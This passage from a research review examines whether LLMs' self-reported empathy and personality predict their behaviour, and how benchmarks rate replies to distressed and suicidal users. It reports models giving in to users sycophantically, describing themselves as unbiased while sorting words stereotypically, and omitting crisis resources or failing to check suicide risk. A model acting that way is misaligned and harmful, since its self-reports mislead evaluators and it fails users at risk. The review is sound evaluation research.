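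Contreras also found that a question's format can change how models rank. Some of his items described a situation and asked the model which of four responses it would give, and others asked it to rate a statement about the same habit. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Both formats are self-reports, so the difference can't come from models failing to behave as they claim. STAR also moves from rating a statement to responding to a situation, and that change alone may explain some of its mismatch.

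### An inventory and an ability test for the same models

The closest comparison with the human correlation would come from giving a group of models both a self-report inventory and an ability test. Williams and Rosman (2025) did this in *Heartificial Intelligence* with 11 models between June and November 2024. Their tests included the STEU, which contains the item about Eve's departing neighbour. The self-report was the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (TEQ), which has 16 statements and a maximum score of 64.

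| Model | STEU, share correct | TEQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.15 | 1 |
| Phi-2 | 0.21 | 0 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.24 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.48 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.53 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.59 | 9 |
| Copilot | 0.59 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 14 |

Williams and Rosman compared the models with people on each measure but did not correlate the measures with each other. The correlation between emotional understanding and self-reported empathy, calculated from their published averages, is about 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.93. If this estimate is accurate, models that understand emotions better also report more empathy, and the link is much stronger than in people.

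There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. Five of the 11 models scored exactly zero on the questionnaire, which is hard to do because half the TEQ's statements are reversed. Under the standard scoring, answering "never" to everything gives 32. The zeros probably come from models that declined to answer or denied having feelings, or from adding up ratings without reversing any. In that case, the score measures how a model handles a question about its feelings rather than how much empathy it claims.

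General capability could also produce most of the correlation. The three strongest models have the three highest scores on both measures. Without them the correlation falls to 0.37, which is indistinguishable from zero for eight models. The self-ratings also barely separate these three. On a third test, naming emotions from photographs of people's eyes, GPT-4o got 83% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, though their TEQ scores were only 1.5 points apart.

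Williams and Rosman conclude that models are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy, or sharing what others feel. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats this as a tentative finding but cautions that researchers have adapted the human instruments only superficially. The caution seems right, because the first half of the conclusion depends on tests with answer keys and the second on a questionnaire, so the results can't separate a difference between kinds of empathy from a difference between kinds of measure. Self-report results are also inconsistent across studies. *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities* (2023) also reported self-ratings below those of people on almost every dimension of an empathy questionnaire, but GPT-4 rated itself far above people on the different questionnaire that Huang and colleagues used.

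In an earlier study, *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, both the TEQ and the STEM, the test with the item about Lee. They wanted to know whether creative models resemble creative people, so they correlated each measure with creativity. They did not correlate the two measures with each other.

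In these results, the STEM and the TEQ have the same rank correlation with creativity, 0.5026, and a second rank statistic also matches to four decimal places. This would happen if the test and the questionnaire put the six models in the same order, which would make the rank correlation between them 1. The chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 720. The matching statistics would also occur if somebody copied a column of the table by mistake.

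Zhao and colleagues must have counted many answers from the same model as separate observations, so their significance levels don't help to decide. They report p < 0.0001, but with six models a rank correlation of 0.50 has a p-value of about 0.3. Neither their study nor Williams and Rosman's can supply the missing estimate, so whether ability tests and self-reports diverge in models as they do in people is still an open question.

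### Why two dozen models are too few

The precision of a correlation depends mainly on the number of respondents. To calculate a 95% interval, statisticians first convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For a correlation of 0.26 in a study of 25 models, z is 0.266 and its standard error is 0.213, so the interval on the z scale is 0.266 ± 1.96 × 0.213, or −0.152 to 0.684. Converting back to correlations gives an interval from about −0.15 to 0.59.

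| Number of models | A study of this size | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Zhao and colleagues | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| 11 | Williams and Rosman | −0.40 to 0.74 |
| 25 | Taubenfeld and colleagues; Contreras | −0.15 to 0.59 |
| 56 | Meyer and colleagues | 0.00 to 0.49 |
| 114 | None of those described here | 0.08 to 0.42 |

If the correlation in models were the same as in people, a study of 25 models would have only about a one in four chance of finding it statistically significant. A nonsignificant result from such a study therefore wouldn't prove that self-ratings are worthless in models, or even that they are less informative than in people.

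Andric's work shows how far small samples can mislead. He also had the models sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" by whether they belonged with self-interest or with concern for others. In a pilot with eight models, those that linked altruism more strongly with good words made less altruistic choices, with a correlation of −0.63. With 24 models, the correlation was 0.22.

The intervals in the table also assume that the models are independent, which they are not. The 25 models in STAR come from nine developers, and 13 of them from just Google, xAI and Mistral. A second Gemini probably adds less information than a first Claude. Suppose that 25 models come in five families of five, and that family accounts for half the variation in both self-ratings and behaviour. A standard approximation for the effective number of models is

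n / (1 + (m − 1) × f₁ × f₂)

where m is the size of each family and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of variation that family accounts for in the two measures. This gives 25 / (1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 12.5. The interval around 0.26 would then run from about −0.35 to 0.72.

The true shares are unknown and may be smaller. Andric found no significant differences between developers in altruistic choices, but he tested so few models from each that he could have missed sizeable ones. Contreras repeated his analysis leaving out each developer's models in turn, and none of his conclusions changed. This is a useful check that one developer's models weren't driving the result, but it doesn't narrow the intervals.

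Scores that bunch together cause a different problem, because they shrink the correlation itself. If selecting similar models reduces the spread of one measure to a fraction *u* of what it was, a correlation of *r* becomes approximately

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Halving the spread of scores would reduce the correlation from 0.26 to 0.13, and on some tests the leading models already score close together. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine of these models tasks in English and Chinese. Seven of the nine scored between 64% and 70% on the English task about socially appropriate behaviour. Scores varied much more on the Chinese task of recognising a psychological crisis, from 34% to 77%. The choice of test could therefore determine whether a correlation appears at all.

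Adding small and old models would widen the spread of scores, but it would also bring back the problem in Williams and Rosman's data, where the most capable models scored highest on everything. Researchers could try to control for general capability statistically, but for some tests that would leave very little to study. Scores on the original *EQ-Bench*, for example, rose and fell almost exactly with scores on a general exam, and *EQ-Bench*'s developers had listed agreement with general benchmarks as a desirable property. A better sample would be models of similar capability that were trained to converse in different ways, provided their scores still differed.

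## When a model's self-report predicts its behaviour

Several studies give models a questionnaire and then a behavioural task borrowed from psychology, such as a gambling game. None of these tasks measures emotional skill, but one comes close to testing a problem in emotional support, where a model drops its own opinion to agree with the user. Broad personality questionnaires predict almost nothing about how models do these tasks. Questions about one specific behaviour predict it better, but partly because the questionnaire itself changes the behaviour.

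### Personality scores and choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the capacity to control impulses and stick to goals. Six of the models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The larger ones included Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model also did four tasks:

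- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, but a bad card loses points and ends the game.
- **Implicit bias.** The model assigns words such as "gentle" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, for instance Black or White.
- **Honesty.** The model answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. This yields two scores, one for overconfidence and one for inconsistency.
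- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no. It then sees the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and the score is how often it switches.

For most pairs of a trait and a behaviour, the researchers based the expected direction of the link on studies of people. Agreeable people, for example, tend to take fewer risks and ingratiate themselves more. The researchers ran each model 27 times with slightly different settings and tested whether, within each model, behaviour changed with trait scores.

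About 24% of the links between trait scores and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction seen in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The percentages for individual traits imply 84 significant links out of about 350, with 44 in the expected direction. If trait scores were unrelated to behaviour, we would expect only about 18 significant links. Some of the links may therefore be real, though 27 near-identical runs of one model are a weak basis for significance tests. But a developer could not have known in advance which way a link would go, so the scores would have been useless for predicting behaviour.

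Self-reported agreeableness, the trait closest to empathy, predicted behaviour best. Twelve of its 16 significant links with behaviour were in the expected direction, which could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

The largest models matched the human patterns somewhat more often. Counting every link, significant or not, Qwen3 235B agreed with the human pattern on 82%, GPT-4o on 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 64%, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance. Newer models have replaced all 12 models tested, and the study left out reasoning models, so its results may not hold for current systems.

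### An agreeable character that does not give in more

Han and colleagues also used persona prompts, which change self-reports far more than small changes in settings do. One told the model that it was a character who is "agreeable, cooperative, empathetic". The researchers then measured how well a score revealed whether the persona was switched on. In this kind of analysis (logistic regression), a coefficient *b* means that raising the score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was on by

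e^*b*

The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. An increase of one standard deviation in the questionnaire score therefore multiplied the odds by about 52, while the same increase in the sycophancy score multiplied them by 1.03. Across three phrasings of the persona, the largest coefficient for sycophancy was 0.32. Similarly, a persona built around discipline raised self-reported self-regulation but had no clear effect on the card game.

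This is good evidence that a persona prompt can greatly change a model's questionnaire score without changing its choices. It is weaker evidence that the persona had no effect on behaviour, because an agreeable person can stick to a moral judgement and express it kindly, and a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show that kindness.

### Asking about one behaviour

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Psychologists who want to predict a particular act usually ask about that act. The best-known framework for this is the Theory of Planned Behavior, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. It holds that people mostly do what they intend, and that an intention depends on whether they think the action is a good idea (attitude), whether they feel others expect it (subjective norm) and whether they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control).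 A proper questionnaire item specifies the action, its target, the setting and the time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate at about 0.47 with behaviour.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. It used the same four tasks but new questionnaires for each. In the card game, for example, a model rated from 1 to 7 how far it intended to follow a cautious strategy over the next 20 rounds. In a separate run, it rated the opposite strategy, going for large gains. For sycophancy, the two strategies were relying on the model's own judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. The behaviour score measured how closely the model's choices matched the strategy it had rated. With 27 combinations of settings and two strategies, each model contributed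 about 54 pairs of scores per task.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the three voluntary tasks (risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy). That average combines intention with whichever other part of the theory the researchers considered most relevant to the task. Intention alone averaged about 0.43, close to the human figure. The Big Five traits correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at no more than 0.07. Across all four tasks, only three of 88 trait correlations were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

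The comparison favours the specific questions more than it should, because the trait scores hardly had a chance. Under matching settings in two separate conversations, a model's Big Five scores were barely related. The correlations ran from 0.01 for openness to 0.10 for neuroticism, and agreeableness was at 0.07. If we treat 0.07 as the reliability of agreeableness here, the usual correction for noise implies that a true correlation of 0.20 with behaviour would appear as

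0.20 × √0.07 ≈ 0.05

which is close to what the researchers found. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain the result, because items on the same trait scale mostly agreed with one another. But that shows only that a model is consistent within one sitting. *The Personality Illusion* varied the same settings, so its near-chance results probably have the same weakness. Both studies are convincing that small ups and downs in a model's trait scores mean nothing. They say much less about whether a model that usually calls itself agreeable is more agreeable than one that doesn't.

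### What happens in separate conversations

Chatbots do not usually fill in a questionnaire before talking to a user, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the settings the same. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between a model's scores in the two arrangements, for its ratings and for its behaviour.

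| Task | Ratings and behaviour, one conversation | Ratings and behaviour, separate conversations | Do ratings repeat? | Does behaviour repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Most of the link survives for honesty. For sycophancy it disappears.

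Suppose a model rates relying on its own judgement at 6 and deferring to the user at 3, then defers on 90% of the dilemmas in a separate conversation. The correlation between its ratings and its behaviour would be strongly negative, because it mostly followed the strategy it rated lower. If it had deferred on 10%, the correlation would be strongly positive. An average correlation near zero means that the models' ratings did not predict which strategy they would follow.

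The negative correlation for implicit bias probably has the same explanation. Models tended to endorse sorting words without bias and then sorted them along stereotyped lines. Training may have changed what models say about bias more than it changed their associations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the models to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it, but the result could occur without any attempt at suppression.

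### How a questionnaire changes what comes next

The sycophancy result came mainly from changes in the models' behaviour, since their ratings were fairly stable. In a fresh conversation, the models gave in to the user on 55% of the dilemmas on average. After a questionnaire about deferring, they gave in on 43%, and after one about independent judgement, they almost never gave in. In Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the reversal between the two arrangements was nearly complete.

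Psychologists call this priming, where something earlier makes a related response more likely later. It can happen simply in a language model because the model computes each answer from the whole conversation so far. If the model has already said that it will rely on its own judgement, an answer that does so is the natural continuation. In a new conversation, that statement is absent and can't influence the answer. The correlation of 0.47 therefore mostly shows that a model's answers fit the earlier text in the same conversation.

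The questions may also have influenced the model, since they were in the conversation along with its earlier answers. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention deferring to anyone, cut the rate of giving in from 55% to 17%. It also made models bolder in the card game, where they turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. To separate the two influences, researchers could keep the questions but change the model's answers.

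Another check in the same study also suggests that the ratings themselves had little effect on sycophancy. For each combination of settings, the researchers compared the difference between a model's ratings of the two strategies with the difference in its behaviour after the two questionnaires. If stated intentions drove behaviour, the models that most strongly preferred independence should have shifted the most. The correlation was −0.02 for sycophancy but 0.46 for the card game, so the strength of the intention did matter in the card game, at least within one conversation.

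Priming can mislead anyone testing a chatbot. A tester who asks a model whether it stands up to users, and then tests whether it does in the same conversation, could conclude that a sycophantic model is independent. Testers could easily make the same mistake with empathy, because a model that has just agreed with 16 statements about caring for others is likely to write a more caring reply than one that has not.

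### Why only two models kept an overall link

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined the results from all four tasks into one correlation for each model. In separate conversations, only Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) had a clearly positive correlation. The other nine models had correlations of 0.10 or below, and four of these were significantly negative.

Few models could have scored well on this combined figure. The link between self-report and behaviour had disappeared for sycophancy and was weak for risk-taking, and the link for implicit bias lowered most models' combined scores. That left honesty, where correlations averaged 0.53 but varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven models were at 0.15 or below. The averaging method gives extra weight to very high correlations, and a second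 method without this weighting gives an average of 0.34.

A good result under one condition may not hold under another. Qwen3 235B agreed best with human patterns in the 2025 study, and in the follow-up its combined correlation was 0.72 within one conversation. In separate conversations the combined correlation fell to −0.14, probably because of the model's reversal on sycophancy, even though its correlation for honesty was 0.95.

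The 54 pairs of scores also make the high correlations for honesty look far better supported than they are. Within one conversation, each model's scores formed two clusters, one for each strategy, with no clear trend inside either. A correlation near 1 can then show only that the model correctly gave a higher rating to the strategy it followed more closely.

There is no obvious pattern to which models' self-reports predict their behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest link within one conversation, at 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same company, had the most negative, at −0.53.

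The researchers also gave the models 30 short personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who enjoys video games. The personas made the ratings more consistent across conversations (for intention, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67). But no model that had lost the overall link regained it, and the average correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. These personas may have been an unfair test, because it is unclear how a discus thrower, for example, should rate his confidence in a trivia answer. They also don't show whether a persona changes how a model bargains.

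These findings concern variation within a model, whereas a developer choosing a chatbot wants to compare models. The study offers very little evidence for that comparison. On most tasks, the researchers scored the same behaviour against two opposite strategies in separate conversations, so behaviour that raised a model's score for one strategy lowered its score for the other. Every model therefore averages about the same, which leaves almost no difference between models for self-ratings to predict.

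The Big Five scores avoid this problem because they involve no strategies. Models with higher neuroticism took fewer risks on average, as expected, but models with higher openness showed more bias, the reverse of the pattern in people. Only these two of the eight results were significant, and they came from just 11 models. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could help people choose between models, but these results are weak evidence for that.

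### What users notice

Yes-or-no dilemmas don't test most of what a person notices about a chatbot. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots, each with its own personality design, and gave them personality questionnaires written for people. They then compared the chatbots' self-reports with the impressions of people who had talked to them.

Zou and colleagues found that the chatbots' scores correlated only weakly with the personality people perceived while interacting with them. They also found that the task and the interaction affect assessments of a chatbot's personality, which is a reason to test a chatbot in the kind of conversation it is meant for.

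Even a strong correlation would not have shown self-knowledge, because a designer's instruction to be agreeable can shape both a chatbot's self-report and its conversation. In that case, the questionnaire would mainly confirm to the designer that the model had followed the instruction.

The self-reports were only weakly related to the overall quality of the interaction, which is closer than personality to what a developer of a support chatbot would want to predict.

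### Models that describe their own training

The best evidence for accurate self-reports comes from models that researchers trained to have an unusual habit. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. The models could often describe the behaviour they had learned.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced this in three open models. They trained one to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. All its answers to questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety fitted its training. A second model, trained to write insecure code, described its code as insecure in 85% of its answers. A third, trained to steer a conversation until the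 other person said a secret word, scored lower, at 66% for one word and 56% for another. But it also had to answer harder questions, including one that required a dictionary definition of the word.

These models may not be examining themselves, though. The researchers found that they could produce nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal computations. A pattern that favours risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The self-report would still be accurate, because the behaviour and the description have the same cause. The patterns were also specific to each habit, so there was no sign of a general ability to know itself. Adding the pattern for risky choices led a model to describe its code as insecure in only about a fifth of its answers.

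*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, describes a stricter test. The researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to make the same predictions from the same information. If a model knew itself only through that information, the other models should have predicted its behaviour equally well, but they did worse. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is good evidence that a model can have information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But these models had been trained to predict their own behaviour, and a chatbot filling in an empathy questionnaire usually has not.

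Self-reports about empathy may not be as accurate for another reason. The fine-tuning experiments trained only the behaviour, so the self-description could change with it. Developers of commercial chatbots probably train both. A model may therefore learn that a good assistant describes itself as warm without learning to treat users warmly.

### Conditions for a useful self-report

Self-reports have predicted best when their items described a specific behaviour. An empathy questionnaire for a chatbot would therefore work better with an item like "When a user tells me that someone has died, I ask about that person before I give any advice" than with "I understand how others feel." But being specific is not enough, because Contreras's items about chatbot habits and STAR's advice statements were also fairly specific, and both predicted behaviour poorly.

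The behaviour also has to be stable. If a model in one conversation asks a grieving user about the person who died, and in the next offers a list of coping strategies, depending on how the user phrases the message, no fixed self-description can predict what it will do. But models can also misdescribe stable behaviour. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, implicit bias was the most repeatable behaviour (0.98), yet models described it least accurately. They may well describe their empathy inaccurately too, since the socially desirable answer is obvious for both.

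Finally, the questionnaire and the behaviour should come from separate conversations. Otherwise, answering the questionnaire may cause the behaviour it is meant to predict. For example, a researcher could ask the model in one conversation how it responds to bereaved users, then send it messages from bereaved users in many others.

Once a model's replies have been collected, its self-report adds little. Self-reports appeal mainly because they are cheap, but behavioural tests in text are cheap too. The whole experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, with around 103,000 calls to 11 models, cost about $200. Self-reports would be more valuable for behaviour that is slow to observe, such as how a chatbot treats a lonely user over several months, but none of these studies tested whether self-reports can predict it.

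## Rated replies to people in distress

A performance test would be useful to developers if it predicted which models reply well to upset users. Checking whether it does requires test scores and rated replies from the same models. Lv and colleagues collected both with a benchmark called FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test). They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer versions have since replaced. The models with the best test scores did not tend to write the best replies.

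### Questions with a key and messages without one

FACET has 480 items, each in Chinese and English. An answer key covers 300 of them, which ask a model to do one of five things:

- name an emotion that someone expresses openly;
- name an emotion that someone is hiding;
- predict how a person in a given situation will feel;
- choose the best way to handle an awkward situation;
- grade the severity of a psychological crisis.

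For the emotion questions, the model picks from 62 labels and gets credit only for an exact match. Under this strict rule, no model got more than 38% of the hidden emotions right in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The expected answer is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models answered "grievance", which is not a serious misreading. Lv and colleagues also chose labels relevant to expressing emotion in Chinese, which may have lowered the English scores.

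The other 180 items are messages from upset users. In one, a woman has prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao Seed 1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, pointed out the hurtful contrast between the two occasions. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to raise the matter with her husband. Most of these items test a single reply, although Lv and colleagues describe this part as dialogue.

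### From comparisons to ratings

A judge compared the models' replies in pairs on five skills: matching the user's mood, showing understanding, helping the user explore a feeling, helping her manage it, and sounding natural. Lv and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. A model's rating rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses, and beating a highly rated opponent raises it more. In the standard version, the chance that model A beats model B is

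1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In Chinese, Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) finished 389 points ahead of GPT-5, for which the formula predicts a 90% win rate. It actually won 88% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. In English the formula predicts 86%, but Kimi K2 won nearly 99%. The formula is only a rough guide here because the researchers used a variant called TrueSkill and gave extra weight to wins by a large margin.

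The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the nine models being compared. It compared each pair of replies in both orders, without the models' names. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing seven candidate judges with three psychological experts. Its overall agreement with the experts, after allowing for chance, was 0.64, slightly below GPT-5's 0.67. But its agreement on naturalness was 0.57, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5, and the researchers gave priority to judging naturalness because other judges overrated correct but formulaic replies.

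That preference is reasonable, but it favoured a judge that is strict about the quality on which GPT-5 did worst. The instructions also penalised English replies of more than 300 words, on the grounds that long replies burden a distressed reader. A judge with different priorities might have ranked GPT-5 higher.

### Good test-takers and good repliers

The table gives each model's average on the questions with a key and its overall rating for replies, with ranks in brackets.

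| Model | Key, Chinese | Replies, Chinese | Key, English | Replies, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% (1) | 1088 (3) | 57% (1) | 1041 (7) |
| GPT-5 | 63% (2) | 825 (9) | 54% (2) | 949 (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% (3) | 994 (7) | 53% (3) | 1079 (6) |
| Grok 4 | 58% (4) | 975 (8) | 47% (5) | 1089 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% (5) | 1054 (4) | 44% (7) | 1164 (2) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54% (6) | 1252 (1) | 50% (4) | 1080 (5) |
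| Kimi K2 | 52% (7) | 1214 (2) | 47% (6) | 1263 (1) |
| Qwen3 235B | 47% (8) | 996 (6) | 40% (9) | 891 (9) |
| GLM-4.5 | 47% (9) | 997 (5) | 44% (8) | 1150 (3) |

GPT-5 ranked second on the keyed questions in both Chinese and English, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 scored below average on the keyed questions in both languages, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English.

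Lv and colleagues conclude that keyed scores have limited power to predict how well a model interacts. They don't report a correlation between the two overall scores, but anyone can calculate one from the ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 156 in Chinese and 158 in English, which gives correlations of −0.30 and −0.32.

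With nine models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.45, which includes both a strong negative correlation and the correlation of 0.26 between self-reports and ability tests in humans. Removing a single model can also change the result substantially. The Chinese correlation weakens to −0.14 without GPT-5 and strengthens to −0.60 without Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agreement between the languages adds little evidence because the same nine models took both versions.

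The interval excludes a strong positive correlation between emotional knowledge and reply quality, which a developer would need in order to choose a support chatbot by its test score. It does not show that models with better emotional knowledge write worse replies.

### It depends on the skill

GPT-5 rated poorly overall, but in English it came second to Kimi K2 among the nine models at helping users manage their emotions. It came last at matching the user's mood and at sounding natural. We would expect this from a model that moves quickly to solutions, since the judge was instructed to reward concrete strategies that suit the situation when rating how well a model helped users manage emotions. A developer who wanted practical coping advice in English would have had good reason to choose GPT-5.

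The exception did not hold in Chinese, where GPT-5 was near the bottom on this skill too. A single rating for "emotional support" can therefore mislead in the same way as a single score for emotional intelligence.

Another benchmark, *TherapyGym* (2026), also placed DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-5, at 0.83 and 0.76, although it used a different judge, Claude 3.7. The researchers also had this judge score 133 real therapy sessions that others had already labelled as high or low quality. In about 93% of the possible pairs of one high-quality and one low-quality session, the judge gave the high-quality session the higher score. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise competent therapy in a transcript, but weaker evidence that it can rank chatbots, whose replies probably differ more subtly than good and bad therapy sessions do.

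### Recognising a crisis

Crisis recognition should be assessed separately because a reply can please the user and still miss that she is in danger. FACET's crisis items describe a person's behaviour and circumstances, and the model grades the risk of suicide from 1 to 5, so guessing would score 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in both languages, with 77% in Chinese and 72% in English, and GPT-5 came second. GLM-4.5, whose English replies ranked third, scored only 46% in English and 34% in Chinese. Kimi K2, whose English replies ranked first, scored 52%.

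These scores overstate how often the models miss danger, because FACET counts false alarms and missed danger alike as wrong answers. Most models erred by rating a crisis as more serious than the experts did. For instance, several gave a raised risk level to someone who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. A false alarm may irritate the user or drive her away, but it is a different failure from overlooking a suicidal person.

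Grading a written case is also easier in one way than talking to the person, because the description already contains the relevant facts, which a chatbot may have to ask for in a conversation.

### What clinicians see in simulated conversations

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians judge whole conversations. Language models simulated users with ten profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the user talked about it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each served as the chatbot in 30 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of an AI.

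Of the clinicians' ratings, 31% were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm". Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, which is good for this kind of judgement. But when two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

Agreement between GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, and the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81. By GPT-4o's ratings, the most frequent serious failure was not checking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe when the chatbot should have, which happened in half of the 90 conversations. The scale rates supportiveness separately, so a warm tone can't make up for this failure.

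The simulated users were the weak point. Clinicians found how the users communicated only "somewhat realistic", and some said the users repeated themselves. Their ratings of how openly a user talked about suicide matched the intended level only 37% of the time. Bentley and colleagues point out that people who reveal little are the hardest to help, so a benchmark must simulate them reliably.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

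Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested more models with shorter conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, 419 of them with several turns, almost always three. For each conversation, a clinician revised a list of criteria that a model had drafted and gave each one a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is

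sum of the weights of the criteria it meets / sum of all the weights

If acknowledging the user's pain is worth 12 points and naming a crisis line is worth 18, a very sympathetic reply that doesn't name a crisis line scores 12/30, or 40%.

Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether each reply met each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, their agreement with individual clinicians was 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. Of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88%, and the median model scored 71%.

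The median model met 85% of the criteria for compassion, by weight, but only 46% of those for de-escalation (practical steps to reduce the user's distress). Several models scored above 85% on compassion and below 50% on de-escalation. Rating only their compassion would have greatly overstated how good they were at crisis support.

Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the problem, it missed at least one action the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service, 35% of the time. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% of the responses still offered some route to human help, so most were incomplete or generic guidance.

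A further experiment tested whether the models failed criteria because they lacked the necessary knowledge. For each failed criterion tested, the researchers showed the model its own reply and one that met the criterion, and asked which was the better message to send. Separately, they revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. In cases that made up 85% of the weight models had lost on failed criteria, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not prefer it. In cases that made up only 4%, it could not tell the replies apart.

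This may explain why a test with an answer key would be a poor guide to crisis support. Such a test can measure whether a model recognises a good answer, but the models here mostly recognised what the clinicians wanted and favoured something else. The models may sometimes have been right. On the criteria about crisis services and other resources, they argued in 39% of cases that leaving the information out was appropriate, and Rein and colleagues leave open whose clinical judgement should decide. Style also affected the models' preferences. When the alternative came from another model instead of a clinician, they preferred it in 34% of cases, up from 10%.

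Reply length complicates comparisons between the two benchmarks. On DistressBench, longer replies to the same user tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43), partly because they had room to meet more criteria. FACET penalised long replies. A model that writes 700 words to a suicidal user could therefore score well on DistressBench and badly on FACET because of length alone.

### When distress emerges gradually

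In the studies so far, the user's distress is usually the subject of the conversation. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, looked at users who mention it in passing. The researchers and three mental health support workers wrote nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. All nine use the same 21 everyday messages, on topics such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. The user also gives five signs of trouble, such as sleeping badly or avoiding friends, either together in the last message or one at a time over the conversation.

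Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted each model's final reply into one of five levels: no acknowledgement, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to seek support, a firm instruction to do so, or dealing with the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had set the minimum level for each scenario. It was always at least a gentle suggestion, so empathy alone never met the standard.

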